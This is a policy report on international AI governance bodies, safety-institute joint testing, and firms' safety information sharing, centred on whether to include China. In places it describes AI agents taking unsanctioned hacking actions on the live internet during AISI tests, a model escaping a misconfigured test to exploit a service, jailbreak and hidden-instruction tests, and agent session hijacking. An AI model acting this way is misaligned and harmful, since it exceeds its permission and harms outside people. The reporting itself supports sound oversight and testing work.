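# International Coalitions on AI Governance and the Question of Including China

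## What international AI coalitions are and what their members share

An international AI coalition is a group of states, sometimes joined by firms, that coordinates policy on artificial intelligence without necessarily signing a binding treaty. Most of this coordination concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of it is best-practice sharing, in which officials and engineers compare how they test models before release, what they do when a model behaves in unintended ways, and which rules have helped. Some governments and researchers want much more, up to a treaty with inspectors, and they disagree about whether China, the second AI power, has to be a member.

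### Why AI rules run into borders

A developer in San Francisco or Beijing can sell access to a model across most of the world on the day it launches. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, can spread even further because nobody can recall it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that a developer that releases weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, and that anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. A national regulator has authority over developers in its own country, but people there also use models developed elsewhere.

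Attacks cross borders just as easily. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, on its page *Open-weight models*, that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users, so an attacker with the model could target people in any country where the browser runs before they received the update.

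Rivalry also discourages restraint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. If a government holds back its best model for three months of testing, for example, that country alone bears the delay, while everyone shares the added safety and a rival that was three months behind catches up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem for institutions that favor stronger safeguards but fear losing ground to faster competitors, and suggests shared evaluation, technical standards and incident reporting as ways to reduce it. These measures help only if they cover the actors who create the hazard, which is why membership is disputed.

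### Four forms of cooperation

Cooperation between states takes four forms, which differ in what the members owe each other.

The least demanding form of cooperation is exchanging information, where members tell each other what they have learned and have no further obligations. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their readiness, looks at whether a country's computer emergency team belongs to an international network, whether the government has signed an information-sharing arrangement that explicitly covers AI, and whether it joins in safety notices and multinational exercises. The weakness of this form is that a member can withhold information without breaking any promise. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) notes that competition gives both states and firms reasons to conceal what their systems can do.

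Common standards go further, because members agree on what counts as a sound test, report or safeguard and each applies the standard at home. The agreement can be very general, as in the ethical principles of UNESCO and the OECD, or China's nonbinding Shanghai Declaration (2024) and Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025). *Physical AI* (2026) argues that states should aim for compatible safety evidence and investigation procedures rather than identical legal systems. Standards become more useful with mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's finding that a developer has complied instead of repeating the assessment.

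In a reciprocal commitment, each side accepts a burden because the other does too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists restraint on training runs above a certain scale, coordinated export controls, and mutual checks as examples that two states might negotiate. A breach by one side hurts the other, so verification becomes important, meaning that each side can check whether the other is keeping its promises without relying on its word. One proposed tool is a cryptographic attestation, a digitally signed statement about what a system is or has done. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an attestation is of little use to a lone regulator that must verify it by itself. If several states set up a shared authority to verify attestations and accept each other's, attestations can support trust across borders.

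A treaty with inspection legally binds its members and gives an outside body the right to check their compliance. The usual models are the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The most demanding proposal for AI may be *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft in which the United States and China would lead talks on banning AI training above a strict threshold, gathering chips in known locations, and monitoring chip production and use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys the many proposals that borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets standards and applies safeguards, and finds that most analyses also stress profound differences between the two fields. An obvious difference is that model weights, unlike uranium, can be stolen by copying them.

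It is unclear whether these forms are steps toward the same goal. The superintelligence draft treats them as a sequence that starts with monitoring and voluntary disclosure and ends in a formal agreement. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* calls binding global coordination unrealistic under present mistrust and recommends bilateral deals and single-sector pilots without waiting for broader coordination. It still gives a reason to begin early. Under the International Health Regulations, which govern how states report disease outbreaks, countries' capacity to act has lagged behind their formal commitments, and the paper predicts that AI institutions will need practice too.

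### What members exchange, and who holds it

| Practice | What it contains | Who mostly holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Test tasks, scoring rules, techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | Developers, specialist security firms, AI safety institutes |
| Incident reports | What failed, under what conditions, whom it affected, how the operator contained it | Whoever ran the system, then national emergency teams |
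| Release reviews | Test results, safeguards and remaining risks behind a decision to release | Developers, and institutes with early access |
| Security practice | Protection of model weights, isolation of test systems, monitoring of users | Developers and testers |
| Regulatory experience | Which legal duties worked, what they cost, how firms responded | Regulators |

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks, whatever its official name. These institutes depend heavily on AI companies. Britain's AISI receives early access to core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but Britain has not made testing before release compulsory, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August 2026. The United States finalized a framework for testing models' hacking ability the same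 month, and The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* describes it as voluntary too.

A government can share with its allies only the information it has obtained, and firms' own promises to governments leave the firms a lot of discretion over what they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's policy for models that pose a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Under this policy, the firm will "aim to" tell the authorities and "may" include a description of the model, the evaluation results and the plans for reducing the risk. The assessors gave this 50% because of the words "aim to" and "may".

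*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) considers separately whether the two AI safety institutes should share research, test results, forecasts and detailed methods. Sharing detailed methods would let more institutes run serious tests, but a leak could help criminals draw out the abilities that the tests look for. Sharing results from pre-release tests would build trust among institutes but could damage relations with the model's developer, though less so if the institute waits until the model is public.

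Even so, evaluation methods are probably the easiest of the five for rivals to exchange. Tests measure models without improving them, so cooperation on testing is unlikely to advance the frontier directly, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The same paper identifies tests of cyber-offensive ability as a case where cooperation may require states to share sensitive information.

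### One test on its way to a foreign regulator

A cyber test is therefore a good example to follow. Irregular, a security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, builds tests of whether a model can break into computer systems. One of these tests could plausibly reach the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Each step in that process has a precedent, though the precedents come from different tests.

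The test starts as a set of realistic challenges, a scoring method, and a decision about what tools and how much computing the model gets. Irregular designed and ran a suite like this for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and analyzed the results. Leaks are already a risk at this stage, because if the challenges reach the public web, later models may train on the answers and score well without having the skill.

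A government might then buy the test or commission its own. In 2023 DSIT, the British ministry for science and technology, awarded the American security firm Trail of Bits a £406,100 contract to develop basic evaluations of cyber capability. A government that did this would most likely lose know-how, because scores depend on how hard testers push a model, and a file of challenges doesn't teach them how to judge that. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly understates what open-weight models can do, because its testers made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance.

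In July 2026 the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, presents 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and records how far a model gets toward taking control. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 browser tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On the network it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. Because of how Kimi K3 was available to them, the testers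 could run only a selection of tests, so their overall estimate of its cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error.

Running such a test can itself do damage, so a government that shares one without sharing how to contain it also passes on that risk. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet in ten of its 122 runs of one cyber challenge. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safety filters, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In a misconfigured test at Irregular, a Meta model got onto the internet and exploited a flaw in an outside service.

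The last step is adoption by the regulator, and the AI Office has been preparing for it. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, spoke at the Office's expert session on evaluation in April 2025, according to Irregular's *Pattern Labs cybersecurity talk at AI evaluations session of EU AI office* (2025). That July, the Office and two other members of an international network of institutes ran the cyber strand of a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The Commission has also invited bids for outside technical help on subjects including cyber offence. Its tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks contractors to bring in existing evaluation tools and develop new ones that stay private to the Commission. The research group FAR.AI won the part on chemical, biological, radiological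 and nuclear threats and will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

A test has legal force when a regulator uses it. The AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for compliance and systemic risk, and the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk or restrict the model's availability. A firm that helped design a test as a favor may become warier once a bad score can keep its product off the market. Keeping the testing tools private makes leaks less likely, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the result or reuse the method.

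### Who is ahead in late 2026

Chinese firms trail American firms by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public models on 3 December and found that the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a score that an American model first reached 93 days earlier. On that measure, a three-month pause by the American leaders would use up almost the whole lead. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates a longer average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023. Other measures put China closer. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in October, one index ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). All these figures exclude models that the laboratories have not released. China also has dozens of strong developers, compared with three American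 leaders, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile". Europe is further behind. The EU has chosen a consortium to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*, and the European Commission (2026) says that Europe will need urgent, large-scale investment to build its own frontier capacity.

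### Where the positions part

Proposals for a wider coalition differ in membership and ambition, and most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. How far is the harm shared? An AI shock is a sudden event, such as an accident, attack or financial collapse, that does large damage across borders. If one would hurt Washington and Beijing alike, each has a selfish reason to help prevent it. If the damage would fall mostly on one of them, the other has less reason to give anything up.
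2. Is China a credible partner? That depends on what its firms and regulators actually do about safety, and on whether outsiders can see enough of it to judge.
3. What will political and commercial rivalry allow? The governments that would have to cooperate on safety also restrict each other's access to technology, and their firms compete for the same customers.
4. What can rivals share, and what can they check? A test for hacking ability is useful to a defender and to an attacker, and a promise to limit training means little if nobody can verify it.
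5. Must China be in from the start? A smaller group could agree sooner and invite China later, but by then it would have written the rules without one of the two countries whose models matter most.

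## Bodies through which governments and regulators exchange practice

Governments already compare their approaches to AI in several international bodies, almost none of which can bind their members. China generally belongs to the large ones, where delegations debate principles and scientists summarize evidence, but not to the smaller ones, where officials run tests together or draft detailed rules.

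### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does the most technical work. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sign of closer focus on the science of testing. Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes earlier that year.

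Membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes creates no legal duties. Its mission statement lists what members "intend" to do "in line with our mandates", including sharing research results "as appropriate". The network's main products so far are three joint tests and a guide for evaluators. The tests had the modest aim of finding out whether institutes in different countries get the same results when they test the same model, which at first they did not.

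In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B through the same public benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams swapped code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much text the model could write (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

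Debugging could not close the gap between the American, Singaporean and British teams' scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, because no team had made a mistake. The same model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the others used basic ones. If a regulator had set a threshold of 80 points, the model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the other two.

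Singapore led the next exercise, on language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how institutes from nine members tested two open-weight models on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. The worst results came from jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where at least one model answered acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

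The institutes also compared human grading with grading by another language model, which testers often use to save money. The two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. The model's most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but graded the answers by Canadian rules, which made a prompt about infringing the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* useless, because that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The same exercise had a cybersecurity strand with over 130,000 prompts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

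Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, proved harder to test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which used simulated tools so that the agents could do no real harm. Some tasks were open requests for fraud. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, or included a trap such as a password among the tweets it had to post. One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%, well below the results for chat. These rates overstate the danger, though, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution.

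A regulator who sees only an agent's safety score can also mistake incompetence for safety. The Canadian team found that one agent protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, but suspected that this was because the agent couldn't follow malicious instructions written in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking tasks, ten times each, and varied the set-up. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results. (Seah and colleagues name Model E in their analysis but Model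 F in their summary, presumably by mistake.) Faults in the test itself mattered more. Signs of a broken environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's on the easier set of tasks. In one task the instructions gave the wrong file name, which accounted for four failures out of ten. Chance also played a part, since about half of the easier tasks were solved on some attempts and failed on others. This is a reason for caution about the language results in both exercises, which rest on a single run per language.

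The United States led the pilot but does not appear among the participants in either later exercise, although the hacking tests used an American institute's version of one benchmark. The country is still a member of the network.

In July 2026 the network (NAAIMES) turned some of these lessons into its first common guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers automatically. It recommends always using the same scoring rules to compare models, but allows evaluators to vary the prompts when testing the most a model can do. It also recommends checking a sample of the automatic grades against human judgment. Both recommendations address problems exposed by the joint tests.

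The guide excludes much of what a government worried about frontier AI would want to test: agents, attacks on safeguards, how a model tends to behave, and how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also does not cover how to interpret results. Members plan to take up agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). As of February 2026, they had not agreed on how much to publish about tests for dangerous abilities, according to the institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

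### Principles and a treaty

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) works on AI policy rather than on models. Its 38 member countries are mostly rich democracies, and China is not one of them. In 2019 it adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments, which are non-binding and cover matters such as transparency, robustness and accountability. Within weeks, the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, so China, as a G20 member, accepted a version of them. The OECD revised its principles in 2024. It also tracks AI incidents from news reports and publishes a standard definition of an AI system.

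The Group of Seven (G7) consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, with the EU taking part. In 2023 Japan used its presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process. That October the leaders issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should, among other things, test models before release, report incidents and protect model weights. Dozens of other countries have since joined a supporting group, and the OECD now collects firms' public reports on how they follow the code. *G7 France*, a volume on the group's 2026 summit in Évian, counts 332 commitments that G7 summits have made on AI, quantum and other digital matters, 70 of them in 2025. It calls these "politically binding", meaning that a government that ignores one answers to the other members rather than to a court. The count does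 not measure how many of the commitments governments have carried out.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has gone furthest toward binding law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed later. Signatories must apply the convention only after they have ratified it and it has entered into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

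The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires parties to make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party chooses how to deal with private firms, and the convention does not cover national security. It is therefore of little use for testing whether a frontier model can hack. The Council has also published a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, which any government can use without joining the convention. China took no part in the negotiations, so once the convention is in force, it can join only by invitation and with the agreement of every existing party.

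### The UN and the scientific reports

China is a full member of the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet once a year. Neither body can bind states. The panel summarizes evidence without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue does not cover military uses.

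The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew representatives of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service. The panel presented its first report there and warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities, according to IISD (2026), a policy institute that follows UN meetings. The meeting covered much besides frontier AI, including a side event on disinformation and trust online, which *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) summarizes. A small country's ministry can learn what the problems are from this kind of exchange, but an engineer is much less likely to learn from it why two laboratories got different scores.

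The International AI Safety Report, an older counterpart to the UN panel, covers only general-purpose AI and its risks. The governments at the first AI summit commissioned it in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. China nominated one of the advisers. A second edition came out in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps rival governments stay involved, since they can nominate a scientist without accepting any rule. It gives regulators a common account of the evidence, including where experts disagree.

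### The summits

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Britain invited China despite domestic objections, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, the EU and more than two dozen others. The declaration recognized that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Some governments also backed a separate statement on testing models before and after release, but China did not. The division between a broad declaration with China and technical work without it therefore dates from the first summit.

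The Seoul summit in May 2024 added promises from sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, to publish safety frameworks that define when a risk would be too great to go ahead. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes, which led to the network's launch six months later. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement.

The organizers of the February 2025 meeting in Paris widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and public-interest AI, and safety was no longer central. About 60 signatories, including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Britain's government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance,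 warned at the meeting against excessive regulation.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first held in a developing country, and its theme was AI's practical benefits. More than 80 countries and organizations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and this time the United States, Britain and China were all among them. Switzerland will host the summit in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028.

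Each host sets its own agenda, so a promise made at one summit can be dropped before the next. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, including Bengio, argue that informal rules and an improvised secretariat have limited the summits' effect on policy. They recommend a lasting secretariat, two tracks of participation, and separate technical meetings, to keep the growing public event from crowding out work on frontier AI.

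### Washington and Beijing in different rooms

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is a briefing that the research organization Brookings prepared for a dialogue on 23 July 2026. The dialogue is part of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings runs with a European think tank for senior officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The forum is a small example of the divide because it does not include China.

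The United States and China have also moved in different directions since Bletchley. The United States refused to sign the Paris text, which China signed. In February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN panel's members, while 117 voted in favor. China has supported the UN and proposed a new global AI organization. American reluctance is not only about China, since Washington has kept its distance from global bodies in general, but it gives China more influence in the bodies the United States leaves. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but this is a modest exception because the declaration is voluntary.

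| Body | Members | What it produces | Binding? | Is China in? | A concrete result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests, guidance for evaluators | No | No | Three institutes found and fixed the cause of conflicting scores |
| OECD | 38 countries | Principles, definitions, incident tracking | No | No, but it endorsed the G20 version of the principles | A definition of AI that the EU put into law |
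| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven countries and the EU, plus a supporting group | Principles and a code for developers | No | No | A common format for firms' reports |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other signatories | A treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | No | A method for assessing risks to human rights |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members; 40 experts on the panel | Scientific reports, yearly debate | No | Yes | The panel's first report, July 2026 |
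| International AI Safety Report | Advisers from about 30 countries and three organizations | Reviews of the evidence | No | Yes, in the first full edition | Full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| AI summits | Vary with the host | Declarations, company promises | No | Yes, though it did not sign in Seoul | Safety frameworks promised by 16 firms |

### Whether exchange has changed what regulators do

The clearest case is the definition of an AI system. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and both the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and the Council of Europe's convention follow it closely. The definition helps determine which products the Act covers, so the officials who worked it out together in Paris affected what European regulators can now supervise.

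The joint tests provide more direct evidence, but mostly about the testers. After the language exercise, the institutes used two judge models instead of one in the agent exercise. They also kept the judge models' verdicts off the human graders' main sheet, because participants had complained that seeing them could sway the grades. Most of these institutes cannot order a developer to do anything.

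The EU's AI Office is the most relevant member here because it both took part in the joint tests and enforces a law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations that others can reproduce and whose results hold up outside the test, which is close to what the network recommends. However, the code came out a year before the network's guide, and the guide cites it, so the regulator may have influenced the network on this point. In their accounts of the joint tests, the institutes describe lessons about method but no case in which a regulator restricted a model or changed a threshold because of the tests. It may be too early for such a case, since the AI Office gained its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026.

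China's regulators are outside this technical exchange, but they can read the network's published guide and test reports and download the datasets from the language exercise. They did not take part when the American, British and Singaporean teams shared their code with each other and found out why their results differed.

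## How AI firms share safety practice with each other and with governments

AI companies are usually the first to learn when a model's safeguards fail, because they run the models and see how people attack them. They share this knowledge privately with each other, under arrangements with governments, and through public promises. Chinese firms join in the public promises but take part in hardly any of the private exchange.

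### Between firms

AI firms share safety practice with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to its *Membership* page, members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that neither SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, nor any startup belongs to the forum. The forum also has no Chinese members.

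In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison training data. The second is threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate a model and how. The third is dangerous capabilities, such as signs that a model could carry out cyberattacks or help someone build a biological weapon. According to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use the information to design tests, improve monitoring or fine-tune a model against a known weakness, but only for safety and security.

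In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which have both harmless and harmful uses. The forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures or individual cases, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share warnings.

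Firms sometimes work in pairs as well. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. The firms tested only models they had already released, and the International Center for Law & Economics says competition law may be the reason.

### From firms to governments

CAISI, the American institute, has testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions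 with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure capabilities that safeguards could hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

The firms get free expert testing in return. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer. CAISI's testers could take over the agent's session about half the time by combining these weaknesses with a known kind of attack. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. In describing the newer agreements, NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no duty to warn other developers whose products might have the same flaw.

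Testing by CAISI is voluntary, as is testing by AISI in Britain. A 2026 executive order asked American firms to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Firms reluctant to offer a longer review individually might do so together, but Just Security argues that competition law could stop them.

Twenty organizations filed reports with the OECD under the Hiroshima code in the first round in 2025. The largest group was Japanese and included Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. The American group included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A few reports came from Europe, Canada, Israel and South Korea, but no Chinese firm took part.

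All twenty organizations answered the same questionnaire, but in their own words, and the OECD does not verify the answers. They also range from OpenAI, which trains frontier models, to a South Korean private school, and many mainly build products on existing models. A regulator can use the reports to see which practices are common, but would struggle to tell from them whether Google tests for cyberattack ability more thoroughly than OpenAI does, because the questionnaire has no question about results on a common test.

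### Public promises

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit nine months later, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in those frameworks.

Most of the signatories published a framework, though several missed the deadline. In December 2025 the research group METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them original signatories. The six original signatories not on the list included Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which makes its promise depend partly on what its competitors do, including those that never signed.

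The law now requires some of this sharing. California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and the EU's code of practice also calls for them.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry group. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These subjects overlap heavily with the Seoul text, but the Chinese commitments do not include a promise to name a threshold at which the firms would stop.

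### How news of one weakness would travel

If engineers at Google found a way to phrase requests that got past their model's refusals on biological weapons, competitors would want to know, because such attacks often work on more than one model. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere found that seemingly nonsensical strings of text, tuned on open-weight models, also worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

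A Google engineer who wants to tell a counterpart at OpenAI about a jailbreak would probably need a lawyer's approval first. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreement makes this easier because it explicitly covers jailbreaks. Google would still decide whether to report the flaw, and it might hold back if the details revealed how its safeguards work or how an unreleased model behaves.

If Google reported it, five other companies could test their own models and train them to resist the attack. SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers would not learn of it through this channel. In February 2026 the forum said it intended to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership, and in May it was still exploring how to share with governments.

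Google could tell CAISI or AISI directly, but neither is a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and California has a similar rule. Both rules mostly cover harm that has already happened, so they usually wouldn't require Google to report a flaw that its staff found before anyone exploited it. The EU's AI Office could still learn of the flaw through a risk report. Firms that follow the EU code must update these reports if a discovery seriously undermines the case that a model is acceptably safe, and a bad enough jailbreak might do that.

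The Frontier Model Forum thinks firms should share information about near-misses voluntarily. It argues that overly broad reporting rules would make serious cases harder to spot, and that firms would tell each other less if every exchange could trigger a legal duty. Both arguments are plausible, but voluntary reporting leaves the regulator dependent on the firms' judgment of what counts as minor.

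### Competition law and other limits

American antitrust law prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm, as Lawfare explains. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak would probably pass that test. An agreement among the leading firms to stop developing a particular AI capability is much riskier, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output.

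Company lawyers have become more cautious since late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on how competitors may work together. Chris Meserole, the FMF's director, told Congress in June 2026 that antitrust concerns had made members wary even of discussing how to spot distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". An article in Just Security calls antitrust fear a central obstacle but accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep firms apart.

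The legal risk became more concrete in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They claim that the firms made an illegal deal that lowers the value of a subscription, but they do not object to each company slowing down by itself.

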